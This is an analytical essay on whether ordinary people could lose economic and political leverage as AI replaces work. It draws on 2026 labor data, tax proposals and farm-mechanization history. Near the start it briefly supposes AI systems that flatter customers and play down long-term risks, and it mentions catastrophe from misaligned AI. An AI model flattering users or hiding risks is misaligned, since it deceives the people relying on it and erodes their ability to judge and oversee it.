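The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would also have AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and there would be few enough leaders to reach an agreement. This depends on *alignment*, meaning the AI does what people intend and tells them the truth. If researchers solve alignment, the author guesses that all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

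The notes also try to make the strongest case for the opposing view. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several groups of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, so companies provide it. People who distrust these systems use them less, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. The author found this scenario more persuasive than expected, but still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

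For most people, the two sides' points of agreement matter more than their dispute. *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives wealth figures that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cited in a November speech. The richest tenth of American households own nearly three quarters of the country's wealth, and the poorer half own 2 percent. If all income came from wealth, and the distribution of wealth did not change, the poorer half would receive about 2 percent of national income. Owning capital would protect some voters, but most would have to rely on the vote.

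### Can the vote survive on its own?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, treats voting as an adequate answer to at least some kinds of disempowerment. It argues that the remedies are political because people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections might continue, but they expect elected politicians to rely on AI for advice, for drafting laws and for carrying them out, so the vote might decide less than it used to.

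Von Knebel asks why powerful people would keep accepting elections. His review of the literature finds three main reasons elites shared power in the past. Growing equality made redistribution less threatening, they needed mass armies, and they benefited from an educated workforce. He expects AI to weaken all three, and considers the automation of work, together with rising inequality, the greatest danger to democracy. Automated armies and easier repression would add to the danger.

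He gives less weight to fear of revolution, which Acemoglu and Robinson put at the center of their theory. One reason is that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, because strikes and large unarmed crowds can also threaten a government. He also considers that small groups could get autonomous weapons, which might keep rulers afraid of the public but would endanger everyone else.

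Elites may have reasons to keep democracy that don't depend on ordinary people's work. Von Knebel cites an estimate that countries' income per person rises by about 20 percent after they become democratic, and many studies find that democracies win more of their wars. Democracies have also been better at gathering and using information. Von Knebel thinks AI could remove these advantages, for example by helping a dictatorship process information that overwhelmed Soviet planners, but he acknowledges that democracy's short history provides few cases to learn from.

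Voters need the leverage their work gives them only when leaders stop holding fair elections or obeying the results, because a general strike can then make the country hard to run. Without that leverage, courts, rival parties and habit might still restrain leaders for a long time. But they would be under more strain in an economy without wages, because poorer voters would have strong reason to demand a large share of investment income, and the owners of the investments would have more to lose from an election.

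### AI use, jobs and pay in 2026

Most of the available data are about AI use and jobs. But a company can use AI without cutting jobs, and workers can lose jobs without losing political influence.

Between 17 and 20 percent of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to 方, with higher rates among large companies. More have probably adopted it since. A firm counts as a user whether it runs most of its operations with AI or occasionally uses it to draft an email, so this measure is weak evidence of how many workers a firm could do without.

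Announced layoffs come closer to measuring displacement. According to the same report, US employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed 121,401 of them, about 20 percent, to AI. That is more than twice the 54,836 cuts they attributed to AI in all of 2025. But they attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year. Employers choose which reason to give, and some may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are poor.

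Layoff counts would also miss people whom companies never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

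The gap of 1.5 million is measured against a trend and is not a count of people replaced by AI. The researchers note that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Their figures on job advertisements point a little more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed.

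According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Barr thinks there has been "relatively little displacement" so far. He sees evidence that AI is creating some jobs and signs that it is replacing younger, less experienced workers in some industries.

Pay could suffer before jobs do, because workers have less bargaining power once their employer has an alternative. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo looked for this effect in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use the AI model Claude. After 2023, occupations that used AI heavily had a 6.7 percent "decline in real wage growth" compared with the others, but no detectable loss of jobs.

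That phrase could mean that pay rose slightly more slowly or that it ended up 6.7 percent lower than it would have been. Edlich and Slok estimate that 5.8 million workers lost a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. This is 6.7 percent of a salary of about $72,000, so the second meaning seems more likely.

The finding fits the idea that AI is weakening workers' bargaining power, but it is far from proof. Higher interest rates also hit some of the same occupations after 2022. The estimated 24.3 percent fall in service workers' pay is suspiciously large, while top earners show no significant effect. It would be surprising if AI had cut service workers' pay that much within two years without costing them jobs.

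The *labor share*, the part of national income paid for work, has also fallen. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The 2026 figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby 2026).

Most of that fall came before modern AI. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the long decline came from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record income.

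A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, also fell, reaching 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, it will be the only year since 1929 in which the figure is below half. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that labor's share had been stable for a century, which these figures contradict. The fall began long before AI could have caused it, so it is poor evidence that their forecast is coming true.

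### What is known about political influence

Workers can still win limits on AI when employers need their labor. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI and from crediting AI as a writer. This is evidence of bargaining power in one well-organized profession, at a time when AI could not yet replace its members.

The 2026 midterm elections are better evidence about political influence. According to Reuters, they swung partly on a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* that voters around the world have soured on the technology. Voters who can punish politicians over AI still have influence, but the elections do not show whether the new Congress will do what they want.

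Surveys measure what people think about AI and work, not how much influence their views have. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where he also works, supported the research. People who thought AI was likely to replace them were not significantly more likely to plan to vote for a right-wing or populist party. They also tended to be more positive about AI's effect on politics, perhaps because many of them expected AI to create work in their industry.

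Respondents who expected AI to harm their whole industry were much more negative about its political effects, and those in Britain were more likely to consider the system "rigged". Jacobs stresses that he can't tell which belief causes which. Someone who already distrusts politics may also expect the worst from AI.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies another kind of disempowerment, in which people who rely on a chatbot may end up acting against their own values. The paper suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone while expressing human values less faithfully. This could eventually contribute to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the paper does not measure whether governments are paying less attention to citizens.

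Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the share of output that goes to AI, counted separately from labor and capital. To assess political influence, researchers would also want to know whether laws follow voters' wishes less closely where AI has replaced more work, which layoff and wage figures don't measure.

### Taxing AI use

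Governments could tax AI to replace the revenue they lose when people earn less. Irwin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national output:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* is how strongly the amount of taxable work responds. If *ε* is 1, the maximum is 37.5 percent of output when capital receives 40 percent of income. It falls to 16.7 percent when capital receives 80 percent, and to zero when capital receives all income.

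Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. With a 10 percent tax, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it bills a customer. The tax would apply to sales to final customers, not to sales between businesses. The customer's country would collect it, so countries without their own AI companies would also get revenue.

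The companies that run the data centers would check how many tokens an AI company had sold. If they couldn't, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two methods. A business could also avoid the checks by running a freely available model on its own computers.

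Taxing computation would be easier to enforce. But if engineers halved the computation needed for a task, the tax would halve too, even though the AI still replaced the same amount of human work.

Opponents could argue that any such tax would raise prices, slow useful applications and drive companies abroad. The United States might also retaliate; it threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest exempting smaller firms, waiting until AI profits are very large, and having groups of countries act together.

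A harder objection, which follows from Kulveit and colleagues' argument, is that a government that replaced income tax with a token tax would depend less on its citizens' work, which the tax is partly meant to prevent. The government would still have some interest in people having money to spend, because customers pay for the tokens. That interest would be weak if most of their money came from the government.

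### Ownership, jobs and personal AI

Wider ownership would give people an income that depends less on the government's yearly budget. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, or citizens could receive shares directly. Irwin and colleagues mention public funds as a possible supplement to their tax.

Politicians could cut the dividend or spend the fund on something else. People who owned shares directly could sell them when they needed cash, which might concentrate ownership again. Shares are also worth having only while courts and governments protect property, so they would help most in countries where ordinary people still had some political influence.

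Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would put jobs first, using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create work in caregiving, education and public services. Workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions, and a cash payment alone doesn't give them that bargaining power. But many of these jobs would depend on public money, so a government that no longer cared about its citizens could abolish them.

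Jacobs's survey partly supports this idea. One fifth of workers said they would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary, and many valued the purpose or companionship that work gave them. But three quarters said they would leave for an income equal to their current pay. For most people, then, a large enough guaranteed income might be an acceptable substitute for a job, even if it reduced their leverage.

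*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. The AI could explain a complicated law or warn its user that a policy would hurt them. This would help only if people had access to honest systems and chose to use them, and the notes describe how customers might come to prefer flattery.

The timing of safeguards is also disputed. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass laws early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens' needs. The notes favor leaving much of the work for later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. Waiting makes sense if the warning signs appear while voters can still act on them. But if wages rise until shortly before they collapse, as in Kulveit and colleagues' example, the clearest economic warning would come very late.

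## Testing the analogy between farm machines and AI

Pay for cotton picking more than doubled during the Second World War, and within about ten years machines were taking over the harvest. The pickers lost leverage soon after a large raise, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen again with AI. But a finding about farms applies to AI only if the conditions that produced it still hold. Farm wages stayed flat after the braceros left, probably because growers had cheap alternatives. That finding should be a fair guide for translators, whose clients can already use AI, but a poor one for plumbers, whose customers don't yet have that option.

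### Other jobs and leftover tasks

Displaced farmworkers could look for work in factories and cities, and they did best when employers there were short of labor. Americans who lose office jobs in 2026 can also look for other work, since the rest of the economy has been adding jobs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the same concern as Kulveit and colleagues, that AI could take those jobs as well. People who kept their jobs would then lose bargaining power too, since they could no longer threaten to leave for a better one. On this point, farm mechanization is probably too optimistic a model for very capable AI, but a reasonable one for AI that can do only some kinds of work.

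Cotton pickers kept their leverage at harvest for decades after tractors arrived, because picking still needed many people at once and rain could ruin the crop if they stopped work. The tasks that AI leaves to people may have neither feature. If AI took over nine tenths of the work in an office of ten, one person could do the rest. The company would need that person's work, but any of the nine former colleagues could do it instead, so asking for a raise would be risky. Workers would keep more leverage if the remaining tasks required a rare skill or a large workforce.

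### Ownership and votes

American farmers owned more than 4.5 million tractors by 1960, so the gains from ownership were spread across much of the countryside, though hired hands shared little of them. By contrast, a few companies own the leading AI systems, and most businesses rent access. A farmer could keep using an old tractor after a quarrel with the dealer, while a business that rents AI depends on its supplier for continued access. Soviet collective farms depended on the tractor stations in a somewhat similar way, but a business renting AI can usually switch to another company or run a freely available model.

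Even if a few companies own most AI, competition may still force them to pass savings on to customers. *How to Count AIs* describes who gains as a hard economic question that depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices in several markets. Lower prices would make people better off, but wouldn't replace the leverage they had as workers. In terms of ownership, most people are therefore closer to the hired hand than to the farm family.

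The main difference in people's favor is that most office workers in democracies can vote, while most Black cotton pickers in the South could not when the machines came. On voting, white farm owners are the better comparison, since they could vote and kept winning federal money long after most of them had left farming.

Workers displaced by AI would find it hard to repeat two of the farm owners' advantages. The Senate gives extra weight to thinly populated farm states, while office workers tend to live in cities. Farm support also became cheaper for each taxpayer as the number of farmers fell. The number of people displaced by AI would grow, so supporting them would cost the remaining taxpayers more each year unless governments could tax the profits from AI.

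### What elites and governments still need from people

Samuels and Thomson's hopeful argument was that landowners with tractors have less reason to coerce workers. Employers in rich democracies seldom hold workers by force, so there is little coercion there for AI to end. The argument might apply to guest workers whose visas tie them to one farm, or to countries that still use forced labor, but not to most of the jobs AI now threatens.

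AI could also give elites a new reason to oppose democracy. The essay *Is democracy a fad?* uses Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to argue that industry made elections safer for the rich. Voters could divide a large estate into small farms, but dividing a car factory would wreck it, and its owners could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Full automation could end that protection, because voters could redistribute investment income without disrupting anyone's work.

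The essay also notes that states have existed for about five thousand years, while democracy has been common for only about two hundred. That is a reason for caution, but for most of that time states governed farming societies, where a few people owned the land and nearly everyone else had to work it. An automated economy would differ from those societies at least as much as it would from an industrial economy. The argument about what owners stand to lose is stronger than the argument from the historical average.

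Farm studies are least able to test what happens when a state stops needing people's taxes and service, because farm mechanization never removed that need. When planters stopped needing pickers, the federal government still depended on millions of other workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Many Black southerners had joined them in northern cities, where they could vote and put pressure on Congress. AI could eventually reduce the state's need for nearly everyone. This is still a prediction, because governments tax wages heavily and rely on human soldiers and officials. One way to track the change would be to measure how far governments shift from taxing wages to taxing AI profits.

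### Is AI spreading faster than the tractor?

A common way to compare how fast technologies spread is to count the years each takes to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption. Interpolating between Olmstead and Rhode's figures puts the share of farms with a tractor at 10 percent in about 1927 and 50 percent in about 1951, 24 years later. Tractors' share of farm horsepower made the same rise in about 14 years. Machines went from harvesting 10 percent of American cotton to 50 percent in nine or ten years, and California's tomato harvesters took less than three.

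AI use at work was already above 10 percent when the polling company Gallup began measuring it. In 2023, 21 percent of US employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year, and 11 percent used it at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*. The share using it at least a few times a year reached 50 percent in February 2026 (Kemp 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*), and the share using it at least a few times a week reached 32 percent in August (Gallup 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The table shows how long tractor use took to rise through the same ranges.

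| Rise in adoption | Share of farms with a tractor | Share of US employees using AI |
|---|---|---|
| From 21% to 50% | about 13 years | about 3 years (use at least a few times a year) |
| From 11% to 32% | about 16 years | about 3 years (use at least a few times a week) |

By this measure, AI is spreading four to five times as fast as the tractor did, though more slowly than the tomato harvester. The comparison overstates AI's speed relative to the tractor, because an employee who asks a chatbot for help every few months counts as a user, but a farmer who hired a neighbor's tractor for a day did not count as having one.

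Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely with the survey question. The share of firms telling the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). When the bureau began asking about any business use, the figure jumped to about 18 percent. By October 2026 it was 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

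Two other sources give higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

Adoption is a poor measure of displacement because people can use a new machine alongside the old method for years. In 1940, most farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. A tenth of farms had a tractor by about 1927, but the share with a tractor and no draft animals didn't get close to a tenth until 1945, about 18 years later.

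AI appears to be at a similar stage in most firms. The executives who used AI averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees in the previous six months, while 2.3 percent said it had increased the number and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. These answers don't show how many jobs each firm added or cut. They also predate the more capable models released later in 2026.

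Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected a 0.5 percent increase. Even the executives' forecast is small given the speed of AI adoption.

The lag before replacement could be shorter for AI than for tractors. Farmers had already paid for their horses and could use them until they wore out, but a company can stop hiring as soon as it has an alternative. Breeders bred fewer colts long before farmers gave up their teams. The fall in advertisements for entry-level jobs in industries that use AI widely may be a similar early sign.

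Output per worker can also mislead. In *Is technological unemployment inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) imagined dividing a constant harvest by the falling number of horses. If ten horses help bring in 100 tons and tractors then replace five of them, the harvest per horse doubles from 10 tons to 20, although horses are becoming less useful to the farmer. Rising output per employee at a company that uses AI therefore doesn't show that its employees have become harder to replace.

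### Are workers like horses?

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in economics, compared people to horses for years and expected people to lose their central place in production as horses had. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains why predicting this for horses would have seemed odd in 1900. A horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, but canals made transport so cheap that people shipped far more, and overall demand for horses held up. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But horses still carried passengers and goods to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

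Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced horses in nearly all their jobs, and the horse population collapsed. Horses had no other work to move to, owned nothing and could not vote.

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning they will be *relatively* better at it. The essay uses an example to show why comparative advantage did not save the horse. A horse can plow one acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plow 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor has time to move another 10 ton-miles. The horse is worth keeping only if that extra freight earns more than the horse's feed, shelter and care cost for the day. Tractors made feed cheaper by reducing the number of horses that needed it, but not cheap enough to save the horse.

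For people, the equivalent is whether a job pays enough to live on. AI might make food and housing cheaper, but it could also lower pay. A simple model in the discussion below the essay treats people who work with equipment and fully automated production as rivals for investment. If α is labor's share of income in the human part of the economy, *h* is the yearly growth in the productivity of people with equipment and *r* is the growth in the productivity of automation, then wages grow each year by

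[*h* − (1 − *α*)*r*] / *α*.

With a labor share of two thirds, wages in the model hold steady if technology that helps people improves a third as fast as automation. If that technology improves by 2 percent a year and automation by 10 percent, wages fall by about 2 percent a year. The model assumes that automation can produce everything people can, which is the point in dispute. Still, it shows that wages can fall even while people's tools improve.

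*Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) gives several reasons why people might avoid the horse's fate. People often want a human teacher, coach or waiter, and they can own capital, vote and revolt. Leontief himself had remarked that horses with a vote might have won "the necessary appropriation from Congress", as quoted in a newspaper column, *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016).

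The history of American farm owners is close to a test of that remark. They had property and votes, and Congress paid them. Black farmworkers in the South had no property, and most could not vote. Congress left them out of the main labor laws of the 1930s. This difference supports Brynjolfsson and McAfee's objection, but it also shows that the objection applies only to people who have property and votes.

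Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) acknowledged that ownership of capital is very uneven, and suggested spreading it through something like Alaska's state oil fund. Alaskans approved that fund by two to one, and it paid each eligible resident $1,884 in 2014. The fund is good evidence that voters can claim a share of income from capital. But $1,884 is far too little to live on, and Alaska's government still needed its residents' work when they voted for the fund. Brynjolfsson (2022) was less hopeful, and warned that concentrated wealth and power could leave everyone else with no way to improve their position.

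### Would owners end up like aristocrats?

People who hope to live on AI investments may have more in common with Europe's landowning nobles than with the horses that farm machines replaced. The nobles entered the Industrial Revolution with much of the wealth and political power. But David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in an interview with Wiblin that English aristocrats missed most of the new wealth, and that kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads.

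The essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* gives several reasons for the claim in its title. The highest returns came from factories and railways, and owning farmland gave nobles no share in them. Nobody could buy a piece of every promising new business, just as ordinary investors can't buy into every start-up today. The people running a company also know more about it than its shareholders do, and this problem would get worse if AI ran the company.

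If even part of the new wealth goes to newcomers, the original owners' share shrinks over time. Suppose the original owners start with everything, the economy doubles each generation, and half the return on their capital goes to other people, who keep all of their own returns. After five generations the original owners are 7.6 times as rich as at the start, but they own only 24 percent of total wealth.

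Readers of the essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and British records largely support them. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) used the value of the estates that hereditary peers left at death. It found that peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War, fell along with the wealth of other rich people, and had no link to farmland prices. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* puts peers' average wealth, in today's money, at more than £20 million early in the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. Money in family trusts would add to these figures.

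British peers lost political power before they lost much money. In 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to block most laws, when peers' property still kept them near the height of their wealth. Britain was a mild case. Other readers mentioned the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty, who lost their thrones in revolutions.

One important weakness in the comparison with AI is that industrialists had their own ambitions, so the nobles lost power as industrialists got rich. Another reader of the essay argued that AI systems that reliably served their owners would be more like industrialists who worked for the nobles. Owners could then keep control as well as wealth. In either case, few people today could live as aristocrats did. The poorer half of American households own so little that, if their work lost its value, they would be closer to the aristocrats' tenants.

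### What one sector can show about all of them

When farmworkers regained some influence or income, they usually had help from people farm machines had not displaced. Northern voters and federal officials helped restore voting rights, factories hired migrants from the South, and city shoppers boycotted grapes. If AI reached every sector, many of those helpers would have lost leverage too. The history of farm mechanization is therefore better evidence about how machines change bargaining between workers and employers than about what a country can do when most of its workers have lost leverage.

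The analogy also can't show how many jobs will remain. Railways replaced coach horses while total demand for horses grew, and American farm employment fell for decades while total employment in the country grew. Horses later lost nearly all their work at once, but they could do nothing about it. There is no historical case of people who could vote and own property but whose labor was no longer needed anywhere in the economy.

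AI may also affect occupations one after another. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) argues that people who expect to be safe for a while underestimate the threat and don't support those already losing work. Its example is digital artists, many of whom waited to see what would happen in 2022, while AI image models were still limited. Farmworkers had a similar experience when Congress left them out of the 1935 labor law, although fear of machines had little to do with it.

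If AI instead threatened many occupations within a few years, displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to turn to, but they would have far more potential allies than cotton pickers had. Most of those allies could vote. They could also strike, if they organized while employers still needed enough of them.
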